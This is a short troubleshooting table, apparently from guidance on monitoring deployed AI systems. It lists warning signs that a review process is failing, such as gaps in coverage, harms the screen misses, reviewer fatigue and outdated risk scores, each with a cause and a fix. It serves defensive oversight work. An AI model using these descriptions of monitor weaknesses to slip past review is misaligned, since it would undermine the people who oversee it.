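| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Yield is high, but almost every find has a known cause | The monitor is revisiting known trouble | Repair the cause, cap that deployment's reviews and count new causes |
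| Incidents fall after reviews of a deployment fall | Less looking | Restore the earlier number of reviews before concluding that the deployment is safer |
| A deployment produces more transcripts than the monitor screens | A gap in coverage | Close the gap and screen the stored transcripts before changing the allocation |
| Users or outsiders report harms that the monitor has no record of | Too few reviews there, or a screen that misses this kind of harm | Replay the case to find out which, then move reviews or change the screen |
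| Reviewers open planted cases but don't report them | Fatigue, unclear instructions or harms too rare to keep attention | Improve screening, training and shifts, since reallocation won't help |
| Random reviews find harms in deployments with low risk scores | A wrong or outdated score | Re-estimate the score and use broad tiers until it is reliable |
| Alerts arrive quickly, but harmful activity continues | Slow or mistaken response | Give responders authority to stop the activity, and pause it automatically if nobody answers |
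| Minimum reviews for all deployments exceed capacity | Too little capacity | Add reviewers, improve screening or run fewer deployments |
| No affordable number of reviews would catch a severe harm in time | Review cannot control this risk | Remove permissions, require approval or suspend the deployment |
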